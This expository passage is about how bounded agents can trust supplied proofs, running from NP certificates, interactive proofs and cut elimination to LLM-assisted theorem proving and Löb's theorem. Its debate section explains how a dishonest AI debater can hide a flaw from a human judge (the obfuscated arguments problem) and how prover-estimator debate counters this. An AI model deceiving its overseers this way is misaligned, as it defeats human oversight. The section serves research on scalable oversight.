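The second condition protects a distrustful agent, because it covers every string that any supplier could send.

Formal proofs fit this definition. Deciding whether PA has a proof of A with at most n symbols is an NP problem (counting n towards the length of the input), and the proof itself is the certificate. Suppose a proof is 1,000 binary digits long and a checker needs n² steps for a proof of n digits. Checking the proof then takes a million steps, or a millisecond on a machine that does a billion a second. An agent that tried every string of 1,000 digits would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰¹. Each extra digit adds about 2,000 steps to the check and doubles the number of candidates.

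A clever search can skip most of the candidates. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with quickly checkable certificates can also be solved efficiently. Kurt Gödel raised essentially this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He wrote that if a machine could search for proofs of n symbols in about n or n² steps, it could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. With such a machine, bounded agents would also have much less reason to adopt theorems from others, since they could find any reasonably short proof themselves.

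As of early December 2026, the question is still open, and the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists it as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review. Two results from that autumn are relevant to it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic produced algorithms that refute the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) explains that this hypothesis is about deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. The hypothesis was that even the best method needs, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

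The new algorithms are faster than that but still not efficient. Their actual running times are different, but as an illustration, a method that took 2^√n steps for n variables would need about a thousand steps for 100 variables and about 10³⁰ for 10,000. So the gap between finding and checking is narrower than many theorists had assumed, but nobody has closed it or proved that it can't be closed.

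*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists have considered a "warmup" for it since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables are easy to compute, but the theorem shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough for the permanent.

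Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that proving VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP, because circuits that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary programs. He thinks an answer to P versus NP is still "far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson is more hopeful. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, he feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

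The definition of NP doesn't require short certificates for no-answers, such as "no trip is shorter than this one". Some problems have them anyway. For the question "is this number composite?", the no-answers are the primes, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate of being prime. Since 2002, an efficient test has made even that certificate unnecessary. It is also an open question whether every problem in NP has short certificates for its no-answers, and most theorists expect that some do not.

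A partial result can be useful. In June 2003, anyone who accepted the bound of 855,528 knew that a better trip through Sweden could save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. A delivery driver would have had no reason to wait for the rest of the proof.

### One book for every question

A certificate applies to a single question, whereas an author writes a textbook before knowing which questions its readers will have. Complexity theorists have studied texts written in advance like this, both for readers who trust the author and for readers who don't.

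Richard Karp and Richard Lipton defined *advice* for a reader who trusts what it is given. For each input length n, the agent gets one fixed string, of length polynomial in n, which it may consult on every question of that length. *P/poly* is the class of problems that an agent can solve efficiently with advice. The string is too short to list every answer. There are about 10³⁰ possible inputs of 100 binary digits, but a string of n³ digits, for example, would hold only a million answers.

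Advice can be arbitrarily hard to produce. Goldreich and Meir (2014) point out in *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly* that it need not even be computable. Suppose the only question of length n is whether the nth computer program halts. One digit of advice, 1 for yes and 0 for no, answers it, although no program could work out all of these digits. An agent given these digits learns facts it has no general method of deriving, and it has no general way of detecting a wrong digit.

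Even trusted advice is probably not enough for all of NP. Karp and Lipton showed that if it were, the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes defined by alternating "for every" and "there is", would collapse to its second level. Few theorists believe that it collapses.

Goldreich and Meir consider a reader who doesn't trust the author, developing an idea that Fortnow, Rahul Santhanam and Ryan Williams introduced in 2009. Their *input-oblivious* proofs use a *universal witness*, a single string that makes the checker accept every x in S of a given length. If x is outside S, the checker must reject every string. An honest author therefore has to write the string without knowing x, but the checker can't be fooled even by a dishonest author who knows x.

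A book of proofs is the simplest case. If S has only polynomially many members of each length, the author can write out a certificate for each of them, and the reader looks for one that works for x.

Sometimes one short string covers far too many cases to list. The *Miller–Rabin test* takes a number x and a second number, called a base, raises the base to certain powers, and checks the remainders after dividing by x. A prime always passes, while an odd composite fails for at least three-quarters of all bases. A failure proves that x is composite without revealing a factor.

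If we choose 33 bases at random, each large enough that its remainder on division by x is practically random, the probability that a given odd composite x of 64 binary digits passes with all of them is at most about (1/4)³³, or 2⁻⁶⁶. There are fewer than 2⁶⁴ such composites, so the chance that at least one passes with all 33 bases is below 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻⁶⁶, or 1/4. Most lists of 33 such bases therefore expose all of these composites. In fact, the first twelve primes are enough. Goldreich and Meir use the same argument to show that universal witnesses exist for every problem with an efficient random test that can err only by missing a yes-answer.

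A dishonest author could supply a list that lets some composites pass, but no list can make a prime fail. The agent can therefore accept the verdict "composite" wherever the list came from, but should accept "prime" only if it trusts the list.

For NP as a whole, the agent could learn nothing more by trusting the author. Fortnow and colleagues proved that every problem in NP has universal witnesses if and only if every problem in NP has trusted advice. Suppose a trusted book contains a program for deciding whether a formula can be made true. The agent uses it to check whether the formula can still be made true with the first variable set to true. If so, the agent keeps that value, and otherwise it sets the variable to false. It then does the same for each remaining variable until all of them have values.

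The agent believes a "yes" only if the procedure ends with values that make the formula true, which it can check itself. The program is therefore just as useful when it comes from an author the agent distrusts. Goldreich and Meir leave open whether every problem in both NP and P/poly has universal witnesses, since one can't always reduce the search for a certificate to yes/no questions about the same problem.

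An untrusted book of this sort can't make the agent wrongly answer yes, but it can still leave the agent wrongly answering no. To rule out the second error, the agent needs to question the supplier.

### Random questions

In an *interactive proof*, the agent and the supplier exchange messages, and the agent chooses its questions partly at random. An honest supplier must convince the agent of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no supplier may convince it of a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repeating the conversation makes both errors as rare as the agent likes. Without randomness, the supplier could predict every question and write down its answers in advance, so the conversation would add nothing to an ordinary certificate.

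The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed, shows what random questions can do. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not b or c).

The supplier claims that four of the eight ways of making a, b and c true or false satisfy it. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, "not b or c" becomes 1 − b + bc, and their product

g(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(1 − b + bc)

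is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The supplier's claim is now that the eight values of g add up to 4.

The supplier first replaces a with X and adds up g over the four combinations of b and c, which gives the polynomial 2X + 1. The agent puts in 0 and 1 for X and checks that the results, 1 and 3, add up to 4. That alone doesn't show that the polynomial is correct, so the agent picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. Although 5 isn't a truth value, g can be evaluated there because it is a polynomial. The supplier now has to defend the claim that g adds up to 11 when a is 5.

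The supplier keeps a = 5, replaces b with the variable X, sums g over c, and sends 4X² − 13X + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which sum to 11 as required. The agent picks b = 3 and gets 7. In the last round the supplier sends 14 − 21X, whose values at 0 and 1 are 14 and −7, which sum to 7 as required. The agent picks c = 2 and gets −28. No variables remain to sum over, so the agent computes g(5, 3, 2) itself. The result is (5 + 3 − 15)(1 − 3 + 6) = −7 × 4 = −28, which matches, so the agent accepts.

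Suppose instead that the supplier falsely claims five satisfying combinations. It must send a first polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 3X + 1, and this can't be the true one. The agent's random 5 turns it into the claim that the next sum is 16, when it is really 11. The supplier then has to invent another polynomial to support that claim:

| Round | Honest polynomial | Dishonest polynomial | Agent's random number | Honest value | Dishonest value |
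|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2X + 1 | 3X + 1 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 4X² − 13X + 10 | 4X² − 8X + 10 | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| 3 | 14 − 21X | 14 − 6X | 2 | −28 | 2 |

Every false polynomial from the supplier passes the check at 0 and 1. But in the final check the agent calculates −28, and the supplier's claim requires 2, so the agent rejects it.

The supplier could have escaped detection only if one of the random numbers had been a point where its false polynomial agreed with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places. Strictly, both sides replace every number by its remainder on division by a prime, here 101, which keeps the numbers small and leaves 101 possible random choices. The degrees in the three rounds are 1, 2 and 1, so the chance that the lie goes undetected is at most 4 in 101.

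With three variables, it is easier for the agent to try all eight combinations. With 100 variables it can't, but the protocol needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g, using a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰ so that no two possible counts are equal modulo the prime. A supplier can also use the protocol to prove that the count is zero, which short certificates may not be able to do. In principle, "some trip through Sweden is shorter than 855,597 units" could be written as a formula, and a supplier could convince an agent that nothing satisfies it without the agent repeating 85 years of computing. The drawback is how much work the supplier may have to do, since the obvious way to produce the correct polynomials is to add up all the combinations.

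A similar protocol lets a weak agent check a supplier's value for the permanent of a large table. If VP ≠ VNP, the agent could not compute the general formula for the permanent with any polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

Adi Shamir extended these methods to show how far interactive proofs reach:

IP = PSPACE.

*IP* is the class of problems whose yes-answers a supplier can prove interactively to an efficient agent. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains every NP problem, the same problems with yes and no swapped, and problems such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

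Every problem in IP is also in PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and calculate how often the most persuasive supplier would succeed. Within PSPACE, an agent that insists on checking can learn everything that a trusting agent can. It cannot learn in general which programs halt, though a trusting agent can be told.

Interaction also prevents the false no answers that an untrusted textbook can cause. Goldreich and Meir consider a supplier who talks to the agent before either knows the question. The supplier sends a program for answering every question of length n, then proves interactively that the program is right about all of them. The agent can then rely on both the program's yes answers and its no answers. This works for exactly the problems in both IP and P/poly.

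### A supplier who speaks an unknown language

An interactive proof requires the agent and the supplier to follow the same protocol. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) consider the case where the two have no common language. Their example is a radio message from an extraterrestrial, but they also have in mind a computer connected to an unfamiliar printer.

Juba and Sudan call a supplier *helpful* for a problem if some efficient agent can solve the problem by talking to it, regardless of what messages the supplier has exchanged before. The last condition excludes a supplier that has the information but secretly tosses a coin before each answer and swaps "yes" and "no" when it lands heads, because no outsider could extract the information.

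The agent tries possible interpreters, which are programs that translate between its own language and the supplier's, and attempts an interactive proof with each. If the translation is wrong, the proof will usually fail and the agent tries the next interpreter. If the proof succeeds, the agent can accept the answer even though it may have misunderstood everything else the supplier meant, because a false claim would very probably have failed the check. With this strategy, the agent can solve any PSPACE-complete problem (one of the hardest in PSPACE) with any supplier that is helpful for that problem.

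Juba and Sudan show that no efficient strategy lets an agent solve a problem outside PSPACE with every helpful supplier. They assume that if a supplier might speak one language, it might also speak any efficient translation of it. One supplier's "yes" may then mean another's "no", and an agent that can't verify the answers can't tell which supplier it has.

This limit is the same as Shamir's, although the agents are in opposite positions. In an interactive proof, the agent understands the supplier but doesn't trust it. In Juba and Sudan's setting, the supplier may be well-meaning, but the agent can still learn only what it can verify.

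The time needed to find an interpreter grows exponentially with the length of the shortest one that works, so 20 binary digits mean about a million candidates and 60 mean about 10¹⁸. Juba and Sudan prove that a slowdown of this kind is unavoidable unless an agent could solve all of PSPACE efficiently with random choices and no help. The slides *Semantic Communication* (2009) include the blunt objection "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2010) acknowledge inefficiency as a principal criticism and look for faster methods when the two sides begin with compatible beliefs.

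The 2007 paper also considers a less capable supplier that has accumulated some "wisdom" and can solve only some cases of a problem. The agent looks for a way to translate the supplier's answers so that they include valid certificates reasonably often. For example, a reader given a table of factors in an unknown notation could guess which symbols stand for which digits and test the guess by multiplying a few entries.

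### Two suppliers who disagree

A second supplier can do some of the checking. Suppose one supplier reports the result of a computation with a million steps, and another says that the result is wrong. The agent asks both what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If their answers match, the dispute is about the second half, and otherwise it is about the first. The agent then asks about the midpoint of the disputed half, and continues in the same way. After 20 questions only one step is in dispute, and the agent carries out that step itself. This works without random questions, provided that one of the suppliers is honest and able to follow the computation.

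Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on work too complex for people to check in full. Two systems argue before a human judge and break the disputed claim into smaller and smaller ones until the judge can decide. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, an efficient judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large software change. The reviewer says that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer who wrote the change traces through the function, and the dispute narrows to how a library behaves and then to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

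Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments with debate. Let x be the product of two huge primes. The dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into six intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater runs the Miller–Rabin test and knows that x is composite, so one of the six claims must be false. But to find out which, it would have to factor x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. (The RSA cryptosystem relies on this.)

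If the honest debater picks an interval at random, it has a one in six chance of picking the one that contains the error, and the dishonest debater then divides that interval into six as well. After eight rounds, the honest debater will have picked correctly every time in only one debate out of 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. In all the others, the judge sees an objector who can't point to a mistake.

An earlier protocol, *doubly-efficient debate*, avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge. This gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the opponent has to do. In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how probable each claim is:

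1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these.
3. The protocol draws a truth value for each subclaim from the estimator's probabilities and works out what they imply about the larger claim. The prover gains if this differs from the estimator's previous probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
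4. The prover chooses a subclaim to divide further. In the last round the judge's decision replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose one of six subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 5/6. Whichever subclaim the prover selects is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 1/6. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error will be at most about 1/36. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little from hiding the flaw.

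Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover strategy, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. The extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is about 260,000 for six subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide its argument into a few pieces at a time.

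The estimator can also cast doubt on an honest prover's correct argument by slightly lowering its probabilities for many subclaims, if small errors in the subclaims add up to a large one in the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

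For example, suppose the claim is that most of six studies support a drug, and four of them do. Overturning one of the four leaves three, which is not a majority. If the estimator picks which one to overturn at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all six subclaims to be true, overturning any one of them makes it fail, and ρ is 6.

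The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows like ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over eight rounds, that is about 65,000 for the majority of studies and 1.7 million for the argument that needs every step. The second figure is no better than picking subclaims at random. A mathematical proof also needs every step, so the protocol helps least with the results that are easiest to check when someone writes out the proof in full.

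The theorem about the protocol needed a correction. An earlier version of the paper wrongly defined stability using the probability of one subclaim given others, which led to an error in the main proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and are now listed as co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

Even the corrected theorem gives an agent less assurance than a certificate would, because it concerns average rewards over many questions and doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right about any particular one. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists without giving a practical way to build one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that training will find a good estimator. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest that debaters could supply proofs that a computer can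 check, and use probabilities only for evidence that is uncertain anyway.

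## Using supplied lemmas to shorten a search

An agent can use a supplied theorem as a step in its own proof, even if the theorem doesn't answer the agent's question. A proved statement used this way is a *lemma*. A single lemma can make an infeasible search easy, but an agent with a large library first has to find the right one.

### A halfway point

Suppose a proof takes d steps and the agent has b possible moves at each step. An agent that searches blindly may have to try about b^d sequences of moves. With b = 10 and d = 10, that is 10 billion.

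If a supplier names a statement five steps from the axioms and five from the theorem, the agent can search for the two halves of the proof separately. This takes about 2 × 10⁵ = 200,000 sequences, fewer by a factor of 50,000. If the supplier also proves the statement, the agent only has to search for the second half, which takes about 100,000 sequences.

So nearly all of the saving comes from knowing which statement to aim for, and having the lemma's proof only halves the remaining search. A true hint from a supplier the agent distrusts therefore saves almost as much search as a proved lemma, because the agent can prove the hint itself. If the hint is false, an agent that gives up after five steps wastes about 100,000 attempts, which is trivial next to 10 billion.

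The lemma saves less when the agent can already rule out most moves. If the agent can narrow each step to two plausible moves, it faces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences without the lemma and 64 with it, a reduction by a factor of only 16.

### The cut rule

Logicians have a separate rule for using a lemma, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s. Write Γ ⊢ C for "C follows from the premises Γ". The *cut rule* is:

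if Γ ⊢ A, and Γ, A ⊢ C, then Γ ⊢ C.

Here A is the lemma. The agent proves A, proves C with A as an extra premise, and then cuts A out. Gentzen also proved the *cut elimination* theorem, which says that any proof with cuts can be converted into a proof of the same conclusion without them. His method replaces each cut with cuts on simpler statements until none are left. In pure logic, then, lemmas can shorten proofs but can't make anything new provable.

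Lemmas can make a proof much shorter. Suppose D is a property of whole numbers, and the premises are D(0) and the rule that D(x) → D(x + 1) for every x. Without lemmas, proving D(1,024) takes 1,024 applications of the rule. But applying the rule twice proves the lemma D(x) → D(x + 2), using that lemma twice proves D(x) → D(x + 4), and so on. The tenth lemma is D(x) → D(x + 1,024), and the whole proof takes about 20 steps. Cut elimination removes the lemmas by copying out the proof of each one wherever it is used, which brings back all 1,024 steps.

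More ambitious lemmas do far better. Write P₀ for D, and define further properties one after another:

Pₖ₊₁(x) means that for every y, if Pₖ(y), then Pₖ(y + 2ˣ).

P₁(0) is just the original rule, because 2⁰ = 1. P₁ also passes from x to x + 1, because adding 2ˣ⁺¹ is the same as adding 2ˣ twice. So P₁ satisfies the same two premises as D, and the argument can start again with P₂. Each new property costs a few more lines. With five of them the agent gets P₅(1), and from there

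P₄(2), P₃(4), P₂(16), P₁(65,536), D(2^65,536).

That last number has 19,729 digits. (The proof also uses ordinary facts about addition and powers of two.) A proof without cuts has to apply the rule at every number below that last number, because if it skipped one, D might hold up to the skipped number and no further.

Buss, in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, credits Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov with showing that removing cuts can lengthen a proof by a *tower of exponentials* (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on) whose height increases with the original proof. Orevkov (1979), in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, constructed a series of formulas whose proofs with cuts grow only linearly, while no tower of fixed height bounds the length of their proofs without cuts. One of these formulas has a 253-line proof with cuts, but resolution,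 a standard method in automated theorem proving, needs at least 10^19,200 clauses to prove it.

There is also a limit to how much removing lemmas can lengthen a proof. Orevkov (1984), in *Upper bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, showed that a proof tree of height h containing l different lines has a cut-free version whose height is below a tower of l twos with h at the top. For h = 4 and l = 3, the bound is 2^65,536. This is too large to be a useful guarantee in practice, but it is computable, which matters for the comparison with Gödel's theorem below.

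### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published *A Curious Inference*, a small argument whose proof is too long to write down in ordinary first-order logic. It keeps the rule D(x) → D(x + 1), starts from D(1), and adds a function f:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), which looks obvious because D holds of 1, 2, 3 and every number after them. The function f grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. f(4, 3) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

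A cut-free first-order proof needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5), according to *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022). First-order lemmas don't make the proof feasible for the agent either. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) quotes Boolos's bound that any derivation has at least f(4, 4) symbols in a textbook system where a derivation may build on its own earlier lines. Each property Pₖ added one exponential, so reaching f(5, 5) that way would take more properties than anyone could write.

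The way out is *second-order logic*, which can also talk about all properties or sets at once. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof then goes as follows:

1. N is itself inductive, so it contains 5.
2. The things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D.
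3. If x and y are in N, so is f(x, y). This takes an induction on y inside an induction on x.
4. So f(5, 5) is in N, and therefore D(f(5, 5)).

Ketland divided the argument into fourteen lemmas, none of which requires calculating f(5, 5), and Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, quickly verified each one.

Benzmüller and colleagues report that current higher-order provers cannot find this proof without help, but succeed when someone supplies two definitions, one of "inductive" and one of the property "f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set". The provers then find the lemmas themselves. A single combined definition is also enough. In one version, the user supplies only the lemma that a property with this definition exists, and the prover E finishes in a few milliseconds.

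The provers can easily prove that lemma, but they don't come up with it unaided. As in the toy search, the supplier helps by pointing to the right thing. This problem is typical of automated provers. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes that their main methods, including resolution, search only for cut-free proofs.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Cut elimination compares proofs from the same premises with and without lemmas. In 1936, Kurt Gödel compared proofs in a system with proofs in a stronger one. Benzmüller and Kerber's *A Lost Proof* uses Boolos's inference to illustrate Gödel's point that proofs can become vastly longer when the order of the logic is too low.

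By the general form of *Gödel's speed-up theorem*, a stronger system can shorten proofs beyond any computable bound. For example, suppose the axiom "PA is consistent" is added to Peano arithmetic (PA). Then for every computable function F, some theorem of PA has a proof of n symbols in the stronger system but no PA proof of F(n) symbols or fewer.

One example is the sentence "This sentence has no PA proof of fewer than a googolplex symbols" (a googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰). If it had such a proof, it would be false, and PA could confirm this by checking the proof, so PA would be inconsistent. The stronger system can therefore prove the sentence briefly. PA can also prove it by checking that no shorter string is a proof of it, but that takes at least a googolplex symbols.

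No computable function bounds how much longer PA's proofs can be than those of the stronger system. Let G be the sentence "PA is consistent", which PA can't prove. For any sentence A, the stronger system has a short proof of "G or A", because G is one of its axioms. PA proves "G or A" exactly when A follows from PA together with "not G". If a computable bound existed, an agent could decide whether A follows from PA and "not G" by searching all PA proofs up to the bounded length for a proof of "G or A". But no program can decide this for every A, just as no program can decide which sentences follow from PA.

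Unlike a new axiom, a lemma is something a bounded agent could have derived itself, and a supplier can prove it from axioms the agent already accepts. A theorem with a one-page proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) plus a new axiom may have no proof in PA alone that would fit in the universe, so an agent that accepts only PA proofs has to do without it.

### Choosing from a large library

So far the agent has had the right lemma. A library contains many others, and each one adds a possible move at every step of the search.

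If the halfway lemma of the ten-step proof is in a library of m lemmas, the agent needs only six steps, one to cite the lemma and five to finish, but it has 10 + m choices at each. Blind search then takes (10 + m)⁶ attempts, which exceeds the original 10 billion once m is above 36. Mathlib, the central library for the proof assistant Lean, contains over 100,000 verified declarations, so searching it blindly would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

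The agent therefore has to pick out a few promising lemmas before it searches, a task called *premise selection*. If a selector offers ten candidates and the right one is among them, the agent has 20⁶, or 64 million, sequences to search. If the right one is missing, the agent searches those 64 million without success and then has to search the original 10 billion. Using the selector shortens the search on average if it finds the right lemma more than 0.64% of the time, so even a bad selector can be worth using.

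Finding the lemma is hard because it may look nothing like the theorem. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that, for prime p, (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) can't be factored into polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Three lemmas from distant parts of the Mathlib library together give a very short proof, and the key one is about cyclotomic polynomials, which the problem doesn't mention.

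Gao and colleagues tested their search system on 69 research-level theorems. They sorted the lemmas each proof needs into groups of interchangeable ones. With ten suggestions per theorem, the system found a lemma from 46.1% of the groups. It found everything needed for a complete proof for 30.4% of the theorems.

A fixed prover, built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, had eight rounds to correct its failed attempts at 100 graduate-level algebra problems. It solved 4 without retrieved lemmas and 20 with them. With lemmas from weaker search systems, it solved between 7 and 16.

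Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran a similar comparison with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and up to 32 rounds. Their search starts from lemmas that resemble the goal and follows links to the results those lemmas depend on. In the simpler of their two modes, the prover writes search queries only after an attempt has failed:

| Problems | Solved without retrieval | Solved with retrieval | Cost relative to no retrieval |
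|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate algebra (100) | 47 | 71 | 1.09 |
| Propositions from recent Mathlib additions (50) | 23 | 41 | 0.78 |
| Olympiad, basic (30) | 16 | 21 | 1.40 |
| Olympiad, advanced (30) | 8 | 10 | 1.88 |

The cost per solved problem fell by more than half on the Mathlib propositions but rose by about 50% on the advanced olympiad problems. A likely reason is that olympiad problems depend more on a trick than on a theorem in the library, though differences of two to five problems in 30 are weak evidence. A more elaborate mode, which also plans the proof and searches before the first attempt, solved 75 of the algebra problems at 1.37 times the cost.

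On the algebra problems, retrieving lemmas helped the prover more than running extra rounds did. It solved 53 problems in eight rounds with retrieval and 47 in 32 rounds without it.

The two studies don't yet show the benefit of retrieval disappearing as provers improve. After eight rounds with the planning mode of LeanSearch v2, the weaker model went from solving 4 algebra problems to 20, a gain of 16, and the stronger one went from 35 to 52, a gain of 17, although the two set-ups differed in some details. Better provers may still come to need libraries less, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a capable agent can skip retrieval and prove the lemmas it needs on the spot.

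Better retrieval doesn't always lead to many more proofs. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes a tool that selects lemmas and passes them to automatic provers. When its developers trained the selector without the usual randomly chosen irrelevant lemmas, the share of needed lemmas that appeared in its first 32 suggestions fell from 71.9% to 59.5%, but the share of theorems that the full system proved fell only from 34.6% to 33.0%. Presumably the provers could replace or do without many of the missing lemmas.

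### Overlooked lemmas and lemmas of one's own

An agent can also have the right lemma available and fail to use it. In *ShannonProver*, Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) watched AI agents write machine-checked proofs about cryptography. A typical mistake was to replace a call to a procedure with the procedure's code. This looks like progress because the proof assistant accepts the step and the goal changes. But a lemma about the call no longer applies once the call is gone, so the agent may have to prove the same fact from scratch.

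ShannonProver compares the form of the current goal with that of each available lemma and shows the agent the lemmas that fit, with the details filled in. Ma and colleagues tested this on a sample of 40 lemmas. The agents made about as many mistakes as before, and somewhat more on lemmas that required them to invent an *invariant*, a condition that stays true throughout a computation. But they used a much smaller share of their budget to recover from those mistakes.

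On harder lemmas, a single line of search succeeded in only 67% of runs, even when the agent was shown the applicable lemmas. Letting additional agents start from earlier points in the proof raised the success rate to 90%.

ShannonProver also gives a rough idea of how much it costs to come up with the lemmas. Human experts had divided the security proof for the encryption scheme ChaCha20-Poly1305 into lemmas, and ShannonProver proved all of them for $234 in model fees. When it had only the specification and the main theorem, and had to write the lemmas itself, the complete proof cost about $420. It reworked about 20% of its lemmas after trying to prove them. The comparison is loose because a newer model wrote the lemmas, and they differed from the experts' lemmas.

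Why should a program that learns from examples bother with lemmas, if it must find and prove them too? Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, answer this with a model in which a student program learns from a teacher's successful proofs. At each step, the student considers only the k moves it ranks highest. Its chance of finding a proof is at least

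1 − L(η + c·eᵖ),

where L is the average number of steps in the teacher's proofs, η is the probability that the teacher's move falls outside the teacher's own top k, e is the student's error in predicting the teacher, and c and p are constants.

A *flat* student treats every copy of a repeated argument as a new problem, so L counts all the copies. A *hierarchical* student works out which arguments the proof shares and solves each of them once. If the bracket equals 0.01, the guarantee is 80% for the 20-step proof of D(1,024), but there is no guarantee for the 1,024-step version. To reach 80%, the flat student would have to make the bracket about 51 times smaller. If η is negligible and the rest shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training proofs, the flat student would need 51⁴, or nearly seven million, times as many proofs.

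The hierarchical student runs the extra risk of dividing the problem up wrongly. Sonoda and colleagues show that if this risk is small enough, the ratio between the two training requirements can grow exponentially with the depth of the shared structure. However, they compare amounts of training that are sufficient, so a flat student might need much less than the amount given by its formula. A flat student that always recognised two copies of a goal as the same goal could avoid this penalty.

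## Accepting a report that a proof exists

An agent that does all its mathematics in PA comes across an automated theorem prover. The agent examines the program and proves that it displays a sentence only after proving that sentence in PA. The prover then displays a lemma, A, that the agent needs, but not the proof. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains why the agent can't use the lemma.

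The agent has no doubts about the supplier, and it can prove □A, the statement that a PA proof of A exists. But to use the lemma, it has to infer A from □A, and PA doesn't allow that inference in general.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same formal system the machine uses. The machine may act only on sentences it has verified, so it cannot act on the assistant's report that a proof exists. It needs the whole proof and must check every line, even though it already knows the outcome.

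An agent can be in the same position with its own results. Let S be the example from Gödel's speed-up theorem, a sentence equivalent to "S has no PA proof of fewer than a googolplex symbols." If S is false, it has a PA proof of fewer than a googolplex symbols. If S is true, a finite check confirms it, so it again has a proof. This argument is short and can be carried out in PA, so the agent can quickly prove □S, although it will never finish a proof of S itself.

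In *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Weaver calls such cases paradoxes only in the sense that they are highly counterintuitive. People readily infer that a provable statement is true, but building that inference into a formal system causes problems.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

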